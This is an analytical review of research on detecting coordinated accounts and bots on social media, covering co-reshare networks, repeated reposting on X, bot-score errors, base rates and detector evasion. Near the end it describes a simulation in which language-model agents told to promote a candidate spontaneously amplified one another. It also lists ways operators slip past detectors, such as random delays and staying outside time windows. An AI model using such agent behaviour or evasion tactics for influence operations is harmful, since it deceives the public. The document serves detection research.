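The coordinated accounts retweeted 78% of the influential authors who opposed the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccines, but only 15% of the other influential authors. The five authors these accounts promoted most ranked between 37th and 385th in the overall network, so the accounts were not simply retweeting the most popular authors. Efstratiou and colleagues found no sign that the coordinated accounts were more automated than others, and could not determine the accounts' intent. The pattern could come from an organised campaign or from a few hundred people who share beliefs and follow the same doctors.

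### Why honest groups look coordinated

Party members and activists, like members of fan clubs, follow the same people and see the same posts, so they can act alike without deceiving anyone. Those who are very active resemble each other even more.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two accounts' hashtag use would be based on activity and popularity alone. They kept each account's number of hashtags and each hashtag's popularity, but shuffled which accounts used which hashtags. In data that included a Cuban state campaign, the typical similarity expected between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 at 500.

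Two pairs of accounts in the real data both had a similarity of about 0.74. Shuffling produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A fixed threshold would treat both pairs alike. Even the low figure for the less active pair does not prove coordination, because shuffling does not account for shared interests. Two gardeners, for example, will use many of the same rare hashtags.

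Accounts in the UK data were labelled only on the basis of similar behaviour, so Di Marco and colleagues call them coordinated rather than inauthentic. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti (2021) added a measure of propaganda to the same data to judge which communities were harmful. This helps assess what a group spreads, but sincere supporters can spread propaganda too.

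### How far detection methods agree

The traces that researchers choose strongly affect which accounts they find. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, ran 20 versions of detection methods on 26 state campaigns and ranked them by how well their groups matched the platform's labels:

| Method | Average rank out of 20 |
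|---|---|
| Four traces combined, with timing | 3.12 |
| Mentions of the same accounts at similar times | 3.38 |
| Same retweets within 60 seconds | 11.08 |
| Same retweets within 10 seconds | 13.65 |
| Number of retweets in common | 15.35 |

Counting the retweets that accounts have in common came last and failed on the Iranian campaigns. Methods that use a single trace miss campaigns that rely on another, such as hashtags. The UK method refines the simple count by giving rare posts more weight, but it still depends on retweets.

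*Setting the clock* (2026) reports that short time windows capture tightly synchronised groups, while longer ones also detect slower coordination but add more accidental links.

Results also vary widely between campaigns. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine of them, using retweets, hashtags and web links. Their best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It separated operatives from ordinary users almost perfectly in a Venezuelan campaign, with an AUC of 1.0, but scored 0.34 in an Iranian one, where ordinary users tended to look more coordinated than the operatives.

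Researchers can also disagree about what counts as chance. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared four definitions of chance. The loosest assumes that accounts could have acted at any time in the period. The strictest accounts for when each post or hashtag was popular, so that thousands of people reacting to the same news do not look coordinated. For each campaign and trace, the researchers used each definition to classify the operatives as easy, hard or impossible to detect, or as giving no signal. All four definitions gave the same classification in only 22% of cases, but in 65% when the researchers combined the traces.

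The researchers' best combination of trace and definition, retweets of the same post with a loose definition of chance, reached a median F1 of 0.62. They made the task easier by telling the program how many operatives to look for. The program also found unusually dense groups of similar accounts in almost every network, including those where it identified operatives no better than chance. A dense group in a co-reshare network is therefore not enough to show that someone organised it.

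Small groups are especially hard to find in a large discussion. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −log p − 1, where p is the probability that independent accounts would act at least as closely together. One of their tests can detect a group of k accounts among n only if the average score within the group exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

To be detected among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score above 1, which corresponds to a p of about 0.14 for a typical pair. A group of 11 needs an average above 10, or a p of about 1 in 60,000. A small team that avoids acting in close synchrony could therefore escape this test even if all its members follow the same instructions.

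## Repeated reposting on X in 2025 and 2026

A group of accounts can promote a post without acting in close synchrony if each account reshares it repeatedly. Co-reshare networks generally don't show this, because they record whether two accounts reshared the same post, not how many times each did. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first study to measure such repetition. Its data contain about 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026. The reposts come from cascades that began with a post X's software classified as Japanese and that received at least 1,000 reactions (reposts, replies, quotes and mentions).

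### Repost, undo, repost again

On X, users can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which can return it to followers' timelines without anyone writing anything new. X's *Repost FAQs* set no limit on how many times a user can repost the same post, but reposts count towards a daily limit of 1,000 posts per account. The paper's title refers to denial-of-service attacks, in which computers overload a server with requests, whereas repeated reposting takes up readers' limited attention.

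Circleboom's *How to automatically repost your own tweets to reach more followers* openly advertises software that runs the cycle on a timer. It recommends reposting a post after eight hours, removing the repost two hours later and doing this twice. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy bans repeatedly posting and deleting the same content, and using automation to drive attention to accounts or products, but it does not mention repeated reposting. An account that reposts this way may therefore be breaking a rule or just using a commercial scheduling tool.

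The 2022 study *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* found a similar pattern in likes, with groups of accounts repeatedly liking and unliking the same tweet.

Undoing a repost normally lowers the public count by one, so the cycle doesn't necessarily make a post look more popular, but it adds events to a record of every repost. If Fay reposted Ana's photograph 40 more times, Ana's cascade would grow from six events to 46. The unmarked branching factor would rise from 0.83 to 0.98 with no new resharers.

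Many cascade datasets would not show this. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) notes that its data exclude deleted reposts, because the researchers generally collected reposts after the fact. Such data would include only Fay's latest repost. If she made it three days after Ana's post, she would seem to have first reshared the photograph that day.

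### A few thousand habitual repeaters

Toya and colleagues count an account as a repeater of a post only if it reposted the post at least three times, since a second repost may be a mistake. This happened in 0.20% of all pairs of an account and a post it reposted. The typical wait between consecutive reposts was about nine hours, and only about 6% of waits were shorter than a minute.

Seriality is the number of different posts for which an account is a repeater. The researchers call an account a serial amplifier if its seriality for the year was at least 100. These 8,685 accounts were 2.4% of all repeaters, but 88% of the repeat pairs included one of them. The threshold of 100 is a convention, because the number of accounts falls smoothly as seriality rises, with no gap that would suggest a cutoff.

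Serial amplifiers often converge on the same posts. In the table below, a convergence post has at least three serial amplifiers, who make up at least half of its repeaters:

| Type of post | Posts | Share of posts | Share of repeats | Share of direct reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeater | 652,914 | 72.9% | 7.8% | 43.9% |
| Several repeaters, no convergence | 157,368 | 17.6% | 8.9% | 40.3% |
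| Convergence post | 84,804 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 15.8% |

A tenth of the posts received five-sixths of the repeats. Requiring two serial amplifiers instead of three would raise the number of convergence posts to 148,158. Among posts with only one repeater, that repeater was a serial amplifier in 63% of cases.

### A shop giveaway and two spam groups

The post with the most repeaters advertised a convenience store chain's giveaway. People could enter every day by following the chain's account and reposting the post. Over seven days, 18,874 accounts reposted it at least three times, and almost none of them were serial amplifiers.

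The spam groups were much smaller. One Chinese-language post about making money had 2,661 repeaters, who reposted it in daily bursts, and 92% of them were serial amplifiers. An advertisement for adult videos had 875 repeaters, 99% of them serial amplifiers. A detector that counted only repeaters would rate the shop's customers as far more suspicious than either group.

The giveaway's rules explain the customers' behaviour. X tells organisers in its promotion guidelines not to reward whoever reposts the most, but Gleam's *X Giveaway Rules and Guidelines* reports that X recommends accepting one entry per person per day. A week-long giveaway with daily entries gives thousands of unconnected people a reason to repost the same post about every 24 hours.

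Seriality has a similar weakness. Repeating 100 posts in a year takes only about two posts a week, which someone who enters competitions as a hobby could manage by hand. About 12% of the convergence posts contained giveaway vocabulary, so some of the serial amplifiers may be these hobbyists.

### Synchrony and the shift to a daily schedule

Synchrony measures whether accounts act together more often than chance would predict. Toya and colleagues recorded when each account first reposted a post and counted a coincidence whenever two accounts did so within 60 seconds of each other. They compared each pair's count with the number expected if the accounts acted independently. If the expected number were 0.1, only about one pair in 6,500 would have three or more coincidences by chance. The researchers treated a pair as coordinated if it had at least two coincidences and the count was still statistically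 significant after correcting for the number of tests. A post's synchrony is the share of the accounts reposting it that belong to a coordinated pair and coincided on that post.

Synchrony was zero for 55.5% of the convergence posts. The rest ranged from just above 0 to more than 0.9, with no gap to separate synchronised posts from others. A threshold of 0.5 gives 6,360 synchronised posts, and a threshold of 0.3 gives 12,861, which is still only 15% of the convergence posts. A detector that looks for accounts acting within the same minute would therefore have little evidence for most of them.

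Such a detector would also have become less useful during the year. Posts above the 0.5 threshold made up 19.2% of new convergence posts in April 2025, but between 3.1% and 4.8% from October on. Over the same period, the median time between an account's repeats of a convergence post rose from 18.9 hours towards 24 hours.

The same operators may have slowed their accounts down. Of the accounts that repeated posts in the most synchronised way, 84% also did so on a daily schedule. But Toya and colleagues did not follow individual accounts through the year, and X may instead have suspended the fastest groups while slower ones continued.

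Some of the daily repetition looks automated. Among accounts that reposted one post at least five times, 17.8% did so at regular intervals (a coefficient of variation below 0.5), and about two-thirds of these intervals averaged around 24 hours. In most of these cases the time of day drifted, so a personal routine, such as opening X over breakfast, is a less likely explanation. About 94% of the regular repeats were of Chinese-language spam.

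The synchrony score cannot detect this kind of shared schedule because it uses only each account's first repost. If two accounts first share a post an hour apart, then both repeat it at exactly six o'clock every evening, the later matches do not affect their score. A synchrony of zero therefore does not show that accounts worked independently.

Widening the time window would help, but it would also create more accidental links. If one account reposts an advertisement at nine every morning and another at three every afternoon, a 60-second window never links them. A one-day window does, but it also links everyone else who reposted the advertisement that day. *Setting the clock* tested windows of different lengths on an Armenian and a Venezuelan campaign, and the shortest ones almost never revealed a group made up mostly of operatives. But the method that came last in the comparison by Iannucci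 and colleagues, which counts retweets in common, used a seven-day window.

Seriality avoids the problem because it doesn't need a time window for comparing accounts. Toya and colleagues recommend using it to identify groups, then measuring synchrony at several time scales. An operator could respond by replacing accounts before they repeat many posts. Regular gaps between reposts are another possible clue, but time-interval entropy would count gaps of 86,399 and 86,401 seconds as entirely different.

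### Did repetition bring new readers?

If followers get several chances to see a post, more of them should react to it. Toya and colleagues tested this by pairing cascades in which someone had repeated the post early on with cascades in which nobody had. Paired cascades started in the same month and at the same hour, both on weekdays or both at weekends. They had also grown to a similar size along a similar curve by the end of the early period, which lasted between one and 24 hours. The researchers compared how many different accounts had reacted by the seventh day.

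They had no follower counts, so they estimated the usual reach of the most active repeater in each cascade from posts that the account had reposted only once in the previous 30 days. Its reach was the median number of accounts that reacted in the six hours after each of those reposts. They divided the cascades into three equal groups by this reach. With an early period of six hours, the boundaries were 24 and 237 accounts.

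The table gives the typical size of a repeated cascade after seven days as a percentage of the size of its match, calculated from the paper's logarithmic differences:

| Usual reach of the main repeater | Repeats in first hour | Repeats in first three hours | Repeats in first six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Middle | 111% | 73% | 68% |
| High | 130% | 96% | 79% |

Cascades with low-reach repeaters ended up less than half as large as their matched cascades. Across these three periods, final size relative to the match was 10% to 17% larger with each doubling of the repeater's usual reach and 9% to 15% smaller with each doubling of the number of repeats.

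A second comparison paired repeated cascades with cascades in which an account of similar reach had reposted only once. For early periods of three hours or longer, the average difference in size was at most 6%. For a one-hour period, the repeated cascades were about 20% larger. A repost by an account with a large audience may well help a post, but repeating it seems to add little.

Total reactions grew faster than the number of people reacting, because every repeat counts as a reaction. Counting repost events therefore overestimates a post's audience.

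X's recommendation system may help explain why repeats attract few new people. X (2026) describes filters for its "For You" feed that remove posts the reader has already seen and duplicate reposts of the same content. Under those rules, a repeat would mainly give a post another chance to reach followers who missed it. Toya and colleagues could not check this, because they had data on reactions but not on what appeared in people's feeds. They would also have missed any new readers who did not react.

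### Why the comparison does not show cause

People choose which posts to repeat. Someone with a small following may keep reposting a friend's announcement because nobody is responding, while popular accounts may repost something that is already spreading quickly. Matching posts on early growth removes only part of the difference between repeated posts and others, since people can also judge whether a post is likely to do well.

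Most repeated cascades had no suitable match either. The researchers found one for 7.2% of them with a one-hour period and for 0.5% with a 24-hour period, so the results describe an unusual minority. They also chose the design of the comparison while looking at the data, and they present the findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

The minimum of 1,000 reactions could create a further bias. If repeats count towards it, a post with 400 repeats needs only 600 other reactions to enter the data. Heavily repeated posts would then tend to have reactions from fewer people, even if repetition had no effect on growth.

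The comparison also left out 56,943 convergence posts, mostly Chinese-language spam, so it provides little evidence about whether the largest groups of serial amplifiers gained readers.

### Commercial spam and political enthusiasts

To find out what the accounts were promoting, Toya and colleagues searched the first 200 characters of each post for words from several lists. Of the repeats on convergence posts, 98.2% went to text written only in Chinese characters, without the kana that Japanese normally includes. About 11% went to adult content, 9% to offers of money, and only 0.4% to posts with political or election vocabulary. The remaining four-fifths matched none of the lists, but after reading a sample, the researchers judged these posts to be mostly the same kind of advertising.

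*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), a study of overlapping data by members of the same research group, supports this reading. It identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted wording repeated across several accounts. Political claims made up 0.038% of their posts, and in large cascades most reactions to them came from other accounts in the set. A language model sorted the posts by subject, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, but using the human labels would have lowered the political share slightly, to 0.035%. X has since suspended 97% of the accounts.

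These accounts had a median of 1.8 days between their first and last posts. Five daily reposts take at least four days, so these may not be the accounts that reposted on a daily schedule. Such short periods of activity still suggest that some operators replace accounts quickly enough to stay below a threshold of 100 repeated posts.

Spam with commercial text may still serve a political purpose. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) says the Chinese government probably did not run the spambots on X, but warns that they bury political posts in search results. In early 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, alleged that the government used pornographic advertising to bury political posts during unrest, and that it controlled five to ten million accounts. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese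 users* points out that X published no evidence for this.

Ichikawa and colleagues looked for this tactic after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai in November 2024. Posting by the coordinated accounts surged two days later, but only three of their 207,534 posts with text contained words about the attack. About 2.4% contained words about X's payments to users, which had changed that week. This is good evidence against flooding on that occasion, at least among posts that X classified as Japanese.

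Toya and colleagues found 151,409 repeated posts with political or election vocabulary, and 81% had only one repeater. Typically, that account reposted a message for or against a party, or a call to vote, three to nine times. Only 4% were convergence posts, which typically had about four repeaters and no synchrony. Methods that compare accounts do not work when only one account is repeating a post. The account could belong to a paid campaigner or an enthusiastic voter, and the data do not show which.

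Counting repeats also misses networks in which each account reposts a message only once. Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election* (2026) reports that the security company Japan Nexus Intelligence found about 9,400 accounts with bot-like behaviour, such as mass reposting, around the July 2025 election. Toya and colleagues' study period included that election, but their measures would detect only accounts that reposted the same post at least three times.

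## What limits all these studies

Studies of cascades reach different conclusions partly because they judged different things, with different labels, against different groups:

| Case | Unit judged | Features | Source of labels | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retweeting, 2010 | Link | Gaps between posts, spread of posts over accounts | Hand labels, using the program named in each tweet | News, advertisements, campaigns | F1 of 0.96 for automatic activity, on 26 links |
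| Faked popularity (ND-Sync), 2015 | Author | Similarity of the author's cascades | Hand labels from content and profiles | Honest authors, many of them popular | F1 of 0.82 |
| Retweet botnets (RTbust), 2018 | Resharer | Times of the account's own retweets | Hand labels | Moderately active Italian retweeters | F1 of 0.87 |
| US election debate, 2016 | Any account | Influence score | Botometer scores | Accounts with the lowest bot scores | Bots 2.5 times as influential |
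| COVID-19 tweets, 2020 | Root account | Hawkes parameters, perhaps also follower counts | Birdspotter scores | Other heavy posters | Most bots in the less influential cluster, no error rate |
| State-backed accounts, 2010–20 | Any account | Cascades the account started or joined | Twitter's removals | Accounts with similar follower counts | Macro-F1 of 0.987 |
| UK election, 2019 | Group of resharers | Ordinary accounts reached directly | Strongest 1% of similarity links | Random accounts in the same cascades | About as much reach as chance |
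| Repeated reposting, 2025–26 | Cascade | Early repeats | Count of each account's reposts | Cascades with similar early growth | Repeating added little |

The scores in the last column are therefore not comparable. An F1 of 0.82 among popular authors may be a greater achievement than 0.987 among accounts whose records may not have been equally complete. The claim that cascades separate bots from influential users depends on comparing automated accounts with people whose posts drew just as many reshares, and no study in the table made that comparison.

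### Bot scores, hand labels and suspensions

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the kind of score that the debate study used. They requested Botometer scores every day for three months in 2019 and analysed 4,134 accounts. Many of these should have been easy to classify, because they included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, as well as bots that were mostly declared as such.

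Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a Botometer threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study of German politics, and adjusted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser looked at the 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found automation in one case, a setting that copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

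The scores also changed from day to day. About 27% of the declared bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of the US politicians. Which accounts a study counts as bots can therefore depend on the day the researchers requested the scores. A later version of Botometer performed better overall, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected it to have the same problem with changes over time.

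Errors like these can hide or create a difference between cascades. Suppose that 15,000 bots average one reshare per post and 85,000 people average three, so the true gap is two. A classifier finds 20% of the bots, and 59% of the accounts it flags are bots. If the wrongly flagged people are typical, the flagged accounts average 1.8 reshares and the rest 2.7, which shrinks the gap to 0.9. If nobody reshares the wrongly flagged people, the flagged accounts average 0.6 and the rest 2.8, which widens the gap to 2.2. The inactive politicians suggest that classifiers often mislabel quiet accounts, which would make bots look less influential than they are.

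Hand labels have different problems. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 11 collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. They tried to separate bots from humans in each collection using decision trees of at most four yes/no questions about an account.

In one of the most popular collections, a single question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. That question worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another collection, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, probably because the collectors had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. A complex detector can score very well on such data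 by learning how the researchers found the accounts.

Hays and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn patterns that held beyond its training data. They trained it on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different collection each time. In six of the ten tests, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots found and the share of humans recognised) was between 0.52 and 0.57, while guessing gives 0.5. The collections with much better results shared accounts or labelling methods with the others. The classifier used only simple profile counts, such as followers and tweets, so the test does not show that cascade features would also fail. Nobody has run an equivalent test on cascade features across this many collections.

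According to Hays and colleagues, the people who labelled the RTbust accounts, one of the collections, identified bots by suspicious patterns in the timing of their retweets. Decision trees without timing data reached 71% accuracy, 22 percentage points below the best detector, which had those data. RTbust may therefore have scored well partly because it detects the same patterns the labellers looked for.

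Suspensions and removals are based on evidence that outsiders lack, such as login records, but they cover only the accounts a platform caught. If 100 operatives join a discussion and the platform removes 60, the other 40 are counted as "ordinary users" in the comparison group. A perfect detector would flag all 100, and the test would count 40 of them as false alarms. A worse detector that recognised only the kind of operative the platform already catches would score higher.

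### Matching cascades on size

Even if the labels were accurate, many cascade features would still depend on cascade size. The branching factor of a complete, unmarked cascade carries the same information as its size, and large cascades also tend to last longer, have shorter gaps between reshares and form deeper trees. Two groups of accounts can therefore differ on a dozen features when the only difference is how often people reshare their posts.

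Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed how much cascade size can matter. They re-examined a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which had found that false news on Twitter spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. False news had larger cascades, but when Juul and Ugander compared samples of false and true cascades with identical sizes, almost all of the structural differences disappeared.

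Juul and Ugander also re-examined Twitter cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, and found that these still differed in structure when matched by size. Matching can therefore separate differences in how much content spreads from differences in how it spreads.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains the false-news result with two standard models of contagion, each run at two levels of infectiousness. In both models, cascades of the same size had the same range of shapes at either level. In one of the models, any cascade that reaches four people consists of three infections and four recoveries. Infectiousness affects how likely those events are, but not their order or who infects whom, which together determine the tree.

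In the unmarked Hawkes process, the branching factor affects how large cascades get, but it doesn't affect the timing of reshares among complete cascades of the same size. If bots' and people's complete cascades of equal size still differ in timing, the cause must be the memory kernel or something the model leaves out, such as bought retweets.

An invented example shows how easily size can pass for timing. Suppose that the average gap between events is 60 minutes in cascades of two events and six minutes in cascades of 20, whoever wrote the post:

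| | Cascades of 2 events | Cascades of 20 events | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 90 | 10 | 54.6 minutes |
| People | 50 | 50 | 33 minutes |
| Bots, matched sample | 50 | 10 | 51 minutes |
| People, matched sample | 50 | 10 | 51 minutes |

Bots' audiences seem to reshare posts more slowly in the full data, and a classifier could use the time gaps to identify bots, but this difference disappears in the matched samples.

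A study of bots would need to match cascades on more than size. Researchers would start with accounts whose labels do not depend on timing or follower counts, such as accounts they bought retweets from or bots whose owners have declared them. They would pair each cascade started by a bot with an equally large one started by a person with a similar number of followers. Both cascades would start at a similar hour and be observed for the same length of time. The researchers would then train a classifier on the timing of reshares in some pairs and test it on others, with no account or cascade appearing in both sets. If the matching worked, a classifier that used only cascade size and follower count should do no better than guessing.

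If timing still separated bots from influential users, that would be good evidence that bots get a different kind of reaction. If accuracy fell to chance, the earlier successes probably came from differences in popularity.

Matching would discard much of the data. Toya and colleagues found matches for about 7% of their repeated cascades at best. Matching would also discard some of the most suspicious accounts, because an account with three followers and 200 reshares per post may have no honest counterpart.

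Adjusting for size statistically keeps more of the data. Toya and colleagues did this for posts that several serial amplifiers converged on. Reactions to these posts typically peaked after six hours, whereas reactions to other repeated posts peaked within the first hour. The difference remained after they adjusted for the number of accounts that reacted, so popularity alone did not explain it.

Rumour detection gives a rough idea of how much a post's spread reveals about its origin or nature. In *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media*, Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2022) fitted one marked Hawkes model to true rumours and another to false ones, then classified new rumours by which model fitted better. On 13,650 cascades, this gave an AUC of only 0.69. The models used follower counts, topics and cascade structure as well as timing, and some of their modest success may have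 come from false cascades being larger. The AUC was about the same after 30 minutes as after 24 hours, which suggests that later reshares added little information.

### Too few reshares, and missing ones

Many accounts do not get enough reshares for any test of timing. Suppose that reshares of two accounts arrive after random delays that follow an exponential distribution, and that researchers have n delays for each account. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two average delays is about

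√(2/n)

If one account's audience takes twice as long to reshare as another's, the difference reaches two standard errors at about 17 reshares per account. If it takes only 20% longer, each account needs about 240. An account that gets one reshare for every ten posts would have to write 2,400 posts to get 240 reshares, and its audience might well change in the meantime. Researchers can pool the cascades of many similar accounts, but the result describes the group and may be wrong for any one member.

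Even the available reshare data don't record the path a post took from account to account. DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed the same cascades in ten ways and compared their depth, breadth and average distance between accounts in the tree. Of the 135 comparisons between methods, 122 showed a statistically significant difference. Giving more weight to recent reshares made the trees deeper and narrower. With thousands of cascades, even a small difference can be statistically significant, but a study that finds deeper cascades for one kind of account should at least check that the result holds under other reconstruction methods.

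Some reshares are missing from the data. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) covers nearly five million cascades on X but omits reshares by private accounts, which its researchers could not track. Data collected after the fact also lack deleted reposts, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* could reconstruct cascades for only some of its posts. If bots delete more reposts than people do, or people are more likely to have private accounts, the gaps will differ between the two groups.

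Datasets also become less useful as they age. Hays and colleagues had to leave out two that contained only account numbers, because too much time had passed to download the accounts again. Anyone repeating a cascade study from 2016 or 2020 faces the same problem.

Twitter (now X) ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023. Toya and colleagues still collected a large dataset through X's paid interface, but they included only cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, which excludes nearly everything that ordinary accounts post. A detector developed on such data would have no examples of a bot whose posts get 20 reshares.

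Bluesky broadcasts its users' public actions, including reposts and their removal, in a stream that anyone can record. This makes it a much better place to study complete cascades, if researchers record the stream live. However, Bluesky is far smaller than X, and its users and bots may behave differently.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for non-public data. In principle, this could include what appeared in people's feeds before they reshared a post, or the records of suspended accounts. Either would fill a gap in all the studies in the table, but an application must concern a risk in the EU, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger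 its security or trade secrets.

### When one account in a hundred is a bot

Even complete data and a good detector produce mostly false alarms if bots are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people, and that 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots. It flags 90 bots and 495 people, so only 15% of its flags are right. The same detector looks very different in samples with other proportions of bots:

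| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 0.03 |

The AUC is the same in every row because it does not depend on the proportion of bots. A paper that reports only an AUC, or an F1 on a balanced sample, therefore leaves out the share of flagged accounts that would be bots on a real platform, which is what the platform most needs to know before it suspends anyone.

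Balanced samples can also make a useless detector look passable. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* tested several methods on 32 state campaigns, with equal numbers of operatives and ordinary users. A method based on shared hashtags had an F1 of 0.67 in nine of the campaigns, the same as flagging every account would.

If 1% of accounts are bots, the detector in the example must wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,000 for 90% of its flags to be right. Existing tests are too small to establish such a low rate. A test would need about 3,000 confirmed humans and no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. ND-Sync was tested on 270 honest authors and wrongly flagged five of them.

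A detector with 15% precision can still be useful for deciding which accounts to examine. A team that checked all 585 flagged accounts would find 90 bots, compared with about six among 585 accounts chosen at random. Wrongly flagged people would lose little if a human reviewed their accounts next, but a great deal if the accounts were automatically suspended. These errors would also be concentrated in particular groups, since a detector that wrongly flags one member of a fan club is likely to flag hundreds.

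### Operators who adapt

These studies all measured error rates on accounts whose operators may not have known what the researchers were looking for. An operator who does know can add random delays, spread reshares over a day, mix in unrelated posts or recruit real users. The slower repetition that Toya and colleagues observed on X may be an example.

Language models could make such changes easier by choosing separately what each account shares. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten were operatives instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom supported the campaign's views and half opposed them. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, reshare and follow one another.

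The researchers gave the operatives no plan for working together. In one version they knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. They mostly amplified one another in all three:

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operatives' reshares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
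| Similarity of operatives' reshares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of ordinary users' reshares | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operative post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Operatives that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as those that held meetings. One agent's stated reason for wanting to reshare a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Without human direction, the agents produced the same pattern that researchers look for in human campaigns, with reshares two and a half to three times as similar as those of ordinary users.

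This is encouraging for detection, but the comparison was easy. The ordinary users came from two opposing political camps, which probably lowered their average similarity. Enthusiastic supporters of a single candidate would have been a harder comparison group. Orlando and colleagues also don't mention telling the operatives to avoid detection. Operatives given that instruction, or running on more capable models, might have reshared one another less often.

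Evidence from a real botnet has a similar weakness. *Behavior Change* includes a test on 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency scams. Comparing accounts' retweets and comparing the timing of their activity each detected the botnet with an F1 of 0.99. The botnet was detectable despite its varied text because its accounts frequently amplified one another.

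The 1,140 human accounts in the test came from four older collections, dating from 2017 to 2019. If their posts are equally old, the accounts could not have retweeted the same posts as bots that used ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. People from four unrelated collections would also have little in common. The result shows that the bots were very similar to one another, but not that a detector could tell them from a fan club.

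### Combining signals

An operator can hide a group of accounts by having them do many irrelevant things. Suppose two accounts reshare the same 20 posts, and each also likes 180 posts that the other does not. If a detector puts all actions into one list, only 20 of each account's 200 actions match, and the similarity is 0.1. If it compares reshares and likes separately, the similarity of their reshares is 1. For this reason, Iannucci and colleagues keep each kind of action in a separate layer and combine the evidence afterwards.

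Their method also replaces fixed time windows with a weight that falls gradually as the delay between two accounts' actions grows. With a 60-second window, a reshare after 61 seconds doesn't count at all, so an operator who knows the window can stay just outside it. With a gradual weight, a slightly longer delay weakens the evidence only slightly, and repeated matches over a long period can still add up. An operator could defeat the separate layers by resharing 180 unrelated posts instead of liking them, but the accounts' followers would then see nine irrelevant posts for every one the operator wanted to promote.

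Changes in an account's own behaviour provide a different kind of evidence. *Behavior Change* describes each account as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a reshare, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The program cuts the string into segments, for example one for each session of activity, and measures how much each segment differs from earlier ones. One of its measures uses file compression:

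distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

Here C is the compressed length, and xy is the two segments joined. If two segments compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 55 together, the distance is 15/50, or 0.3, because the segments have a lot in common. If they compress to 88 bytes together, the distance is 0.96.

People's behaviour usually changed moderately from one segment to the next. Some bots hardly changed at all, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because a new owner had given them a new purpose. On a mixed collection of bots, this measure reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer. On state campaigns, it did much better on average than methods that compare accounts with one another, but the best method varied:

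| Campaign | Same retweets | Timing of activity | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Uganda, second campaign | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| China, first campaign | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Venezuela, second campaign | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Average of 32 campaigns | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Shared retweets identified the Spanish and Ugandan operatives almost perfectly but the Chinese and Venezuelan ones not at all. An operator who avoided one signal could still leave another. The averages are too favourable to the behaviour measure because its classifier was trained on other labelled accounts from the same campaign. Operatives changed in similar ways within a campaign but differently across campaigns, so the classifier might do much worse on a new one. Many of the ordinary users also had sparse records for the weeks studied, which could have made them easier to recognise.

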